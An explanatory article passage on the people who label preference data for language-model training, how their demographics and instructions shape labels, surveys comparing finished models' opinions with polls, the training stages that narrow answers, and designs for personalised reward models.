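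Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Three-quarters were under 35, and ten described themselves as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. About half the team didn't reply, so the survey gives only a rough picture. When Stiennon and colleagues surveyed the annotators for OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, the 21 who replied were more likely to be White and American. OpenAI seems to have drawn on quite different people for two projects that it published less than two years apart.

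The hiring process also favoured people who already judged as the researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' labels with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement, both on flagging sensitive text and on ranking responses. The company couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for.

Ouyang and colleagues list several influences on their models' alignment besides the annotators. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI chose those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The researchers think one system cannot be aligned with everyone's preferences at once.

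OpenAI's more recent research draws on much broader groups. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) included 685 of those people and 297 others from 31 countries. The participants in both studies may differ from the people who label OpenAI's training data.

### When a model learns the annotator

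If a few people produce most of a dataset, a model may learn their habits instead of the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using three language-understanding datasets in which annotators had written much of the text. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples.

The researchers trained BERT, the small language model used in the hate-speech experiment, with and without a code identifying who wrote each example:

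| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The code can help if people have habits that give away the answer. For example, someone might tend to make the correct option the longest, which is a useful clue only on that person's questions. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant.

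BERT could often also identify a prolific annotator from the text alone. Geva and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a person's examples that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. For the five most prolific annotators in CommonsenseQA, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91. In MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly among annotators, it stayed below 0.5.

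To test how well models handle examples from unfamiliar annotators, the researchers held out all the examples from five people, trained on the rest, and compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five different sets of people in each dataset. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower in all five tests, by 12 to 23 percentage points. In the other datasets, it was lower in about half the tests. The 23-point drop is based on only about 44 questions, so its size is uncertain, but a drop in all five tests is harder to attribute to chance.

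Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on held-out annotators simply because those people wrote harder questions. They held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. If the questions were simply harder, such a small change should have made little difference, but accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed in MNLI, which suggests that a large dataset with many contributors is less vulnerable to this effect.

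Preference annotators usually don't write the responses they compare, so a reward model can't recognize them by their writing style, but it could still learn their tastes. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on held-out annotators, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. The models didn't receive the annotators' identities, so the test repeats only part of Geva and colleagues' design.

Those held-out annotators had passed the same screening as the rest. Annotators whom OpenAI hired without screening also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. But the training annotators chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time, so the comparison was easy and people with different values could agree on it.

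### Asking for a view or imposing a policy

Instructions can make a varied group of people produce nearly uniform labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own judgement, so the labels work like survey answers. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs labels of this kind. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, which is what a social media company needs to enforce a content policy.

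The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

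Because the assignment was random, the groups should have held similar views about hate speech. With the guidelines, annotators judged what the policy said about a post instead of what they thought of it themselves. Agreement rose because 20 people were now reporting the opinion of whoever wrote the guidelines.

The figures imply that the less common label made up about 17% of labels in the group with detailed guidelines, close to the 20% in the other two groups. The rise therefore doesn't come from annotators giving almost every post the same label.

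Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal view, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own beliefs. If the same is true of preference pairs, a developer who just asks for "helpful and harmless" responses will mostly get the annotators' own ideas of what those words mean.

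The experiment does not show that the writer of the guidelines can impose whatever policy they choose. Testing that would require giving two groups conflicting guidelines and checking whether each followed its own. Röttger and colleagues also warn that even long guidelines have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgement, and that people's biases can persist even where the rules are explicit.

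The kind of instruction also determines how a developer should interpret disagreement. Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and either can be fixed. Under descriptive instructions, a low kappa may accurately reflect a divided population. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one approach, because labels collected without a clear choice neither survey people's beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

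OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT combined rules with personal judgment. In the final evaluations, OpenAI gave annotators long definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with rules for trading them off. For borderline cases, it told them to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore choose a different response at each stage without any change in values.

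After annotation, it is hard to tell which labels came from the guidelines and which from personal judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label.

Some evidence suggests that instructions to annotators affect the finished model as well as the labels. InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told annotators to reward expressions of uncertainty. They didn't test this by training a second model under different instructions, and they call for more study of how instructions change what a model learns.

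### Comparing the public with OpenAI's policy

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a long public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. The 2025 collective alignment study compared the Spec with the judgements of about 1,000 members of the public.

Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four responses to each and explained their choices. One response came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions about the best answer. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, which the participants didn't read.

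People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is an uncertain measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences. The model may have matched participants partly because it could predict what people like. Having it rank the responses without the Spec would help show how much of the match came from the Spec itself.

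The study also shows how far public input can change a company's policy. Researchers and a reasoning model turned disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI argues that individual judgements can miss wider risks. Someone who likes a persuasive political reply, for example, may not consider what happens if a campaign generates millions of them. That is a good reason not to simply adopt the crowd's preference, but it means the company still decides what the policy says. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

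*CoVal* examines the reasons behind these preferences. Participants rated possible criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. One prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some criteria were for a clear moral objection, and others were for a neutral tone that didn't scold the user. For each prompt, the researchers made a short list of at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. The list for this prompt includes neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone, so a model trained on it would get no guidance on the point that divided people.

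Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria predicted people's rankings of new responses. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. This held for both returning and new participants, so the criteria didn't reflect only the preferences of the people who wrote them. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the criteria matched the resulting order on about 75% of pairs. The average is easier to predict because it removes much of the variation between individuals.

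### A hundred annotators for each conversation

Most datasets have too few labels per item to show how opinion divides within a group. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one with far more. In one part, 123 annotators in the US each judged the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A larger part contains 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from annotators in the US and India.

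For each of the 350 conversations, annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The second criterion could also exclude someone who sincerely found every conversation safe. About 60% of the remaining 104 annotators' ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

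Experts who write annotation guidelines and oversee safety evaluations labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the annotators' majority label on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A model trained on the majority label would therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained on the experts' labels.

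Part of that gap may come from using the majority vote as the label. If 45% of annotators consider a conversation unsafe, it is still labeled "safe", so an expert who calls it unsafe contradicts the label even though nearly half the annotators gave the same answer.

People in the same demographic group also disagreed with one another. Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within five ethnic groups, and the result depended on the measure. Latine annotators had the highest agreement on a standard reliability measure, but White annotators were the most likely to choose the most popular answer, and multiracial annotators the least likely. The researchers also found that some demographic characteristics affected safety judgements more than others. These comparisons show that groups differ in how much their members agree, but not how much of the variation group membership explains.

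Dividing the 104 annotators by ethnicity left groups of only 13 to 25 people. If about half of a group of 13 calls a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error for the wider population is about 27 percentage points either way, even if the group is a random sample. For a group of 25, it is about 20 points.

Estimates become less certain when annotators are divided into smaller groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) models safety ratings by combinations of characteristics such as ethnicity, gender, age and education. For one small group of Indigenous annotators defined this way, the estimated effect is −0.07, with an interval from about −2.0 to 1.8, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction or no effect.

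### Fifteen hundred people and their own conversations

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of people and topics in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific, including samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

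Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI models to behave. They then held up to six conversations with models from a pool of 21. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about a subject that divides people in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the ratings are descriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense.

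In the survey, participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were far more divided on how much it matters that a model reflects their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Kirk and colleagues sorted people's opening messages into 22 topics and found that some topics were significantly more common among particular groups, though every topic attracted people from varied backgrounds.

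Letting participants choose their topics makes the conversations realistic but complicates comparisons between groups. If older participants give lower scores, they may have higher standards, or they may ask about subjects that models handle badly. DICES avoids this problem because every annotator in its smaller part judged the same conversations, but it contains much less information about each annotator's values.

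Kirk and colleagues found weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. They suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the link. Still, if people's stated preferences predict their choices poorly, a developer has little reason to expect age or nationality to predict them much better.

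### From a group average to a person

Two groups can really differ on average even when knowing someone's group tells you very little about their answer. Answers to the PRISM question about values had a standard deviation of 26. With that spread, if two equally large groups differed by 10 points on average, group membership would explain only about 4% of the variation in answers. If answers were normally distributed, a random member of the higher-scoring group would give a higher answer than a random member of the other group 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

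The gender difference that Ali and colleagues found in toxicity ratings is similarly weak for individuals. With 40% of women and 35% of men calling a response toxic, two randomly chosen women would give the same label 52% of the time, and a randomly chosen woman and man 53% of the time. Asking another woman instead of a man would therefore not help a developer predict one woman's judgement.

Group averages are more useful for deciding whom to recruit. They can show that a pool lacks people who tend to see a problem others miss, and a small difference between groups can change what a model learns. Suppose 53% of women and 47% of men prefer response B to response A. Guessing a person's choice from their gender would be right only 53% of the time, but the majority label would be B in a large pool of women and A in a large pool of men.

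With soft labels, the difference would almost disappear, because the women's reward model would score B above A by only 0.12 and the men's would score A above B by the same amount.

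## Tests of finished models, and whether a pooled score is a value system

Differences between annotators matter to users only if they show up in the finished model's answers. Researchers check this by giving language models survey questions and comparing their answers with people's. These tests have repeatedly found that finished models' answers vary less than people's, but most of the tests can't show whether the annotators are the reason.

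### Matching models to opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center. The questions covered subjects from guns to personal relationships. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, left out any option to refuse, and compared the result with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups.

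Their measure takes the order of the options into account. The Wasserstein distance, W, is the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, counting both how much moves and how many steps it moves. For a question with N options:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

A model can get a fairly high alignment score while always giving the same answer. For example, one question asks how high a priority the government should give to increasing education spending. Of the people polled, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% chose the next option down, 8.2% the one after that and 3.9% "should not be done". A model that always picks "a top priority" has a W of about 0.62 and an alignment of 0.79. A model that spreads its answers evenly has an alignment of 0.71, and one that always picks "should not be done" has an alignment of 0.21.

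The table compares an OpenAI model trained only on internet text (davinci) with one that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback (text-davinci-003).

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

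The newer model is further than the older one from every group in the table. Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, but this is true only of how the groups rank by closeness to the model. The newer model is closest to liberals because its distance from them grew the least. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the nine models was.

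Much of the drop comes from overconfidence. The newer model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. When the researchers exaggerated each group's most common answers, the model's answers matched the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

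The annotators are an obvious possible explanation, because the groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble the young, educated contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues surveyed. Hardly any of those contractors were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. But only 17% of the surveyed contractors were American, so they are an unlikely source of near-unanimous approval for a US president. AI21's feedback-trained model also stayed close to the models without such training, with scores of 0.778 for very conservative people and 0.788 for liberals. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the workforce and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public.

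### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested models on everyday requests instead of poll questions. The team, mostly from Meta, worked with the polling company YouGov to recruit nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, on tasks such as writing and travel planning, and chose the best of four responses to each. The researchers had selected two responses to express opposite values and one to balance them. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

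Most of the prompts tested two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others prefer a secular one.

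The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension and averaged the scores for each person. They then had 21 models write replies to the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which way each reply leaned. On responses the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time.

People's scores varied widely around the midpoint in all five countries. In English, almost all scores from each of the 21 models favoured both secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the models' lowest scores. The models leaned less strongly towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

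Part of the human spread is probably noise. If the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions, each person saw about seven prompts per dimension. With so few, people choosing at random among the three selected responses would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores average across three times as many prompts. The main analysis also leaves out every case where someone chose the Llama reply, which may exclude people who were happy with what models usually write. Neither problem explains why all 21 models lean the same way while people's scores centre on the midpoint.

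This uniformity also limits what annotators can teach, because an annotator who would prefer a religious response can't show that preference if every response in the comparison is secular. Developers usually sample the responses for a comparison at random from one or more models. Sets of four sampled this way included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival response 30% of the time.

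The proposed remedy is to ask one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

To test the effect on training, they took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick whichever response better expressed a target value, such as traditional values. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, fine-tuned models beat their starting versions on the target value only about half the time. With the deliberately varied responses, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied responses make a preference learnable, but not whether people with that preference would like the resulting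 model.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

### Which part of training narrows the answers

A finished model's answers may reflect more than annotators' choices. The model has also learned from an enormous amount of text in pretraining and from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and its developer may have trained it to follow a written policy such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The preference labels may also come from another AI model. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares responses using a list of written principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that this still involves pooling, because someone has to combine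 people's conflicting views to write the list and decide what happens when two principles clash.

To isolate the effect of feedback training, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. Santurkar and colleagues didn't have both versions. They sorted models into types using the companies' incomplete public descriptions, and the feedback-trained type included models that had learned from examples as well as from preferences.

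Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, come closer by testing three open models in matched versions from before and after post-training. They used 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, the model answered as an interviewee in its own words, and a language model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. In the other, the model being tested estimated what share of people would choose each option. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better. Spreading answers evenly over the options would give 0.582.

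| Model | Answering as a person: before | After | Estimating the shares: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Later training made the models worse at reproducing the variety of opinion, but generally better at describing it. Information about how people disagree is still in the model, but its own replies don't reflect it. The form of the question therefore affects what a survey of models finds. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the probabilities a model assigns to answers tend to bunch on one or two options, while the shares it states in words are closer to people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes tests in which rephrasing questions or answers also changed models' replies significantly.

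Grief-Albert and colleagues compare only the start and end of the process. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) follows Llama 3.1 70B through each stage of Tulu 3, an open training recipe. Each version of the model received short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries and predicted their answers to six questions. The table shows the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the real answers, so 1 means the two spreads are equal.

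| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training with DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about half the spread in answers, and preference training restored a little of it. This counts against the view that pooled preferences are the main cause of uniform answers.

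Some loss of spread is justified in this test, because a description of about 60 words can't determine someone's opinions. Even an ideal predictor would keep only about 0.31 of the human spread. The pretrained model's wide spread was also partly error, because the model was right 50.3% of the time, while always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time. But supervised fine-tuning removed more than error, since the average distance between the predicted and real distributions rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

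*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also found that this stage had the most effect. The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen models themselves and tested them during training on 550 questions drawn from PRISM, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration was 38 percentage points higher. The change was almost complete within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the share of neutral answers and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The researchers think the neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side of the WildChat conversations. If so, the Llama model learned to answer this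 way from another model's responses, without any annotator comparing responses.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training then changed little, but their figures are more mixed. Training on the same preference data raised supportive answers on climate change by 1 point with DPO, 20 points with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and 27 points with SimPO, a variant of DPO. The training algorithm can therefore affect which values a model expresses.

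They also explain why the effect is often small. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected responses usually take nearly the same position, so choosing between them reveals little about values. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference training could change the model's positions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues similarly found that ordinary sampling rarely offers people a real choice of values. Both results suggest that common feedback data limits the influence of annotators' values, whoever the annotators are.

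*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma have different value biases, and traces the differences to the pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

| Study | What differs between the models it compares |
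|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Several kinds of training, and possibly the starting model |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues, survey of 21 models | Everything, since all are finished models |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | All training after pretraining, taken together |
| Ziaei | One stage of training at a time |
| Bhatia and colleagues | One stage at a time, with the data and algorithm also varied |

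Even a clean comparison of training stages doesn't isolate the effect of human annotators, because UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind the climate results, consists of AI feedback. The most direct evidence on annotators is still the experiment by Ali and colleagues, in which changing the demographic group that supplied the ratings changed the models slightly.

### Training on the distribution itself

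If finished models are too uniform, a developer could train them directly on the shares of people who hold each view. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters and the poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. For a question x whose answer y has the human share P(y | x), the loss is:

loss = − sum over questions and answers of P(y | x) × log Q(y | x)

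Q is the probability the model gives to each answer, and the loss is lowest when Q equals P, so the model is trained to match the shares themselves. Soft labels for a reward model work similarly, but the developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly, which can turn a narrow lead into near-certainty.

On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's answers by the same amount for every question reduced it only to 0.17. In another experiment, with more Pew polls, training on one topic nearly always helped with others, and training on politics or COVID-19 especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

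The side effects were hard to predict. The model trained on polls became less accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read". That copy did better on the test but kept stopping its jokes before the punchline. These results come from one very small model in a workshop paper, so they show that matching is possible but not how it would work in a commercial assistant.

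Matching people's answers closely may also be the wrong goal. One question in Ziaei's study is whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a ten-point scale where 1 means never. GPT-4o predicted 1 for everyone, while the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o predicted Kenyans' answers poorly, but few people would want an assistant to match them more closely by sometimes telling users that such violence is justified. Santurkar and colleagues similarly ask developers to use their scores as a probe, not as a target to maximise.

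### Whether a pooled score is a value system

Knowing how many people hold a view isn't enough to decide whether an assistant should express it. Critics charge that developers skip that decision and treat the pooled score as a set of values. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society, and classes this as a fundamental limit of the method. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that even one person's preferences are a poor substitute for that person's values.

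A value system normally belongs to someone, but a pooled score may belong to no one, because its ranking can differ from every annotator's, as it did for the 100 annotators who split 60 to 40. On prompts where nearly everyone agrees, the score does reflect values that people hold. A company could also read the rankings its reward model produces and endorse them, but they would then be the company's values, and it would owe the public an explanation for them.

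The score does better on consistency, but only because it is a number and numbers can always be ordered. A reward model therefore ranks the responses to a prompt consistently even when majorities of annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. That consistency isn't guaranteed across prompts, because the Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for just one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Most people would agree that giving dangerous medical advice is worse than writing a clumsy poem, but nothing in the standard loss requires the medical advice to score lower.

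People can also give reasons for their values, and those reasons determine how the values apply to a new case. Chua and colleagues use the example of Malaysia's independence. The answer "1957" refers to the independence of Malaya, and "1963" to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A reward model that scores "1957" higher has learned which date annotators preferred, but not what the choice depends on. Annotators in Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices, so reasons can be collected, but the standard loss doesn't use them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a central problem because they see preferences as products of people's values and reasons, which a record of choices leaves out.

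The score has the least authority on new prompts. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who gave no feedback. It produces a number in every case, however little evidence it has. A person can extend a principle to an unfamiliar case and defend the extension, whereas a reward model extends patterns in its training data, and biases inherited from pretraining can influence how it does so. Even a perfect forecast of what the public would choose would not carry the public's authority, just as a perfectly accurate poll would not entitle the pollster to cancel a referendum.

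### The comparison with an election

The best defence of pooling is that people can accept a score produced by a fair procedure even if it doesn't express anyone's values. An election result doesn't express a value system either. Voters support the winner for conflicting reasons, many want someone else, and the policies that follow may match nobody's first choice, but the losers can still accept the result if the procedure was fair.

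Gabriel (2020) provides a philosophical basis for this reply in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so the task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than to discover which morality is true. On this view, a pooled score is justified if the procedure that produced it is justified, even if nobody holds the views it represents and no reasons accompany it.

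The reply answers the demand for a holder, but it depends on conditions that ordinary feedback collection doesn't meet. One is consent, because annotators agree to do a paid task, not to decide how an assistant will answer millions of people, and the users get no vote. If the annotators were applying the company's instructions, their labels aren't votes either. A developer might argue that people would accept the procedure if asked, but that has to be true even of the people it disadvantages, such as the students in the Pell Grant example.

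Fair representation applies to the replies being compared as well as to the annotators. Forty contractors are too few to represent the public, and a census-matched sample would be a clear improvement. But even a perfectly representative sample has little influence if all the replies share one outlook. When a model writes four secular replies, for example, annotators can only choose which secular reply they prefer.

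The developer also has to choose a rule and defend it. Halpern and colleagues object that reward modelling is usually described as a statistical estimate of what people want, which hides this choice inside a technical step. A fair process would settle on a rule before anyone knew which responses it would favour. They add that a reward model with good properties can still produce a language model that lacks them, so the developer has to check the final answers too. Some questions may not be suited to a vote. Democracies protect certain rights from majority votes, and a developer who never lets an assistant endorse domestic violence is doing something similar, but has to justify that limit without relying on a count of preferences.

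A chatbot answers one person at a time, so on many prompts it doesn't have to override anyone's preferences. For example, it can offer a religious reply to one grieving user and a secular reply to another. An election, by contrast, must produce a single result because everyone in the country will live under the same government.

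## Experiments with reward models for individual users

A personalised reward model can score the same response differently for different people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a separate model for each person would usually take thousands of comparisons from that person. Researchers therefore assume that people's tastes overlap, learn the overlap from everyone's labels, and estimate only a few numbers for each user.

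### Three designs

The first design treats each user's taste as a hidden variable. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent it by z, a short list of numbers, and add z to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's earlier comparisons and returns a normal distribution over z. Training fits the encoder and the reward model together:

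loss = − average of log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's estimate, p is a fixed starting distribution, and KL measures how far q departs from p. The KL penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual labels. The only information variational preference learning (VPL) needs beyond what ordinary RLHF uses is which comparisons came from the same person.

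The scores can still be on a different scale for each user, because comparisons don't determine the scale. Poddar and colleagues correct for this by replacing each score with a Borda score calculated for that user alone, which is the average probability that the user prefers the response to others in the data.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead place people and responses in the same space and assume that people prefer whatever lies closer to their own ideal point. User i's ideal point aᵢ is a mixture of K prototypes that all users share:

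aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K

P(A preferred to B) = h(‖f(B) − f(aᵢ)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(aᵢ)‖²)

The weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, f is a learned map into the space, and h turns the difference in distance into a probability. If only length mattered and the prototypes were at 50 and 350 words, a user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 would have an ideal length of 110 words and would like much shorter or much longer responses less. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt.

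The third design comes from recommender systems, which predict how someone will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write a user's reward as a weighted sum of B shared reward functions:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y)

Training fits the functions and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the functions and fits only that person's weights. PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) uses the same formula. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, whereas PReF lets a user put negative weight on something others like. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) also allows negative weights when it uses such personal models as voters in a group decision.

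The designs overlap. Bose and colleagues show that PAL's second version is a special case of their weighted sum.

### Two users with opposite preferences

Suppose a developer has learned two shared functions, one that rewards brevity and one that rewards detail. A short answer scores (2, 0) on them and a long answer scores (0, 2).

| | Score of short answer | Score of long answer | Chance of choosing the short answer |
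|---|---|---|---|
| User with weights (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.4 | σ(1.2) = 0.77 |
| User with weights (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.6 | σ(−1.2) = 0.23 |
| Both users' labels pooled | Equal | Equal | 0.50 |

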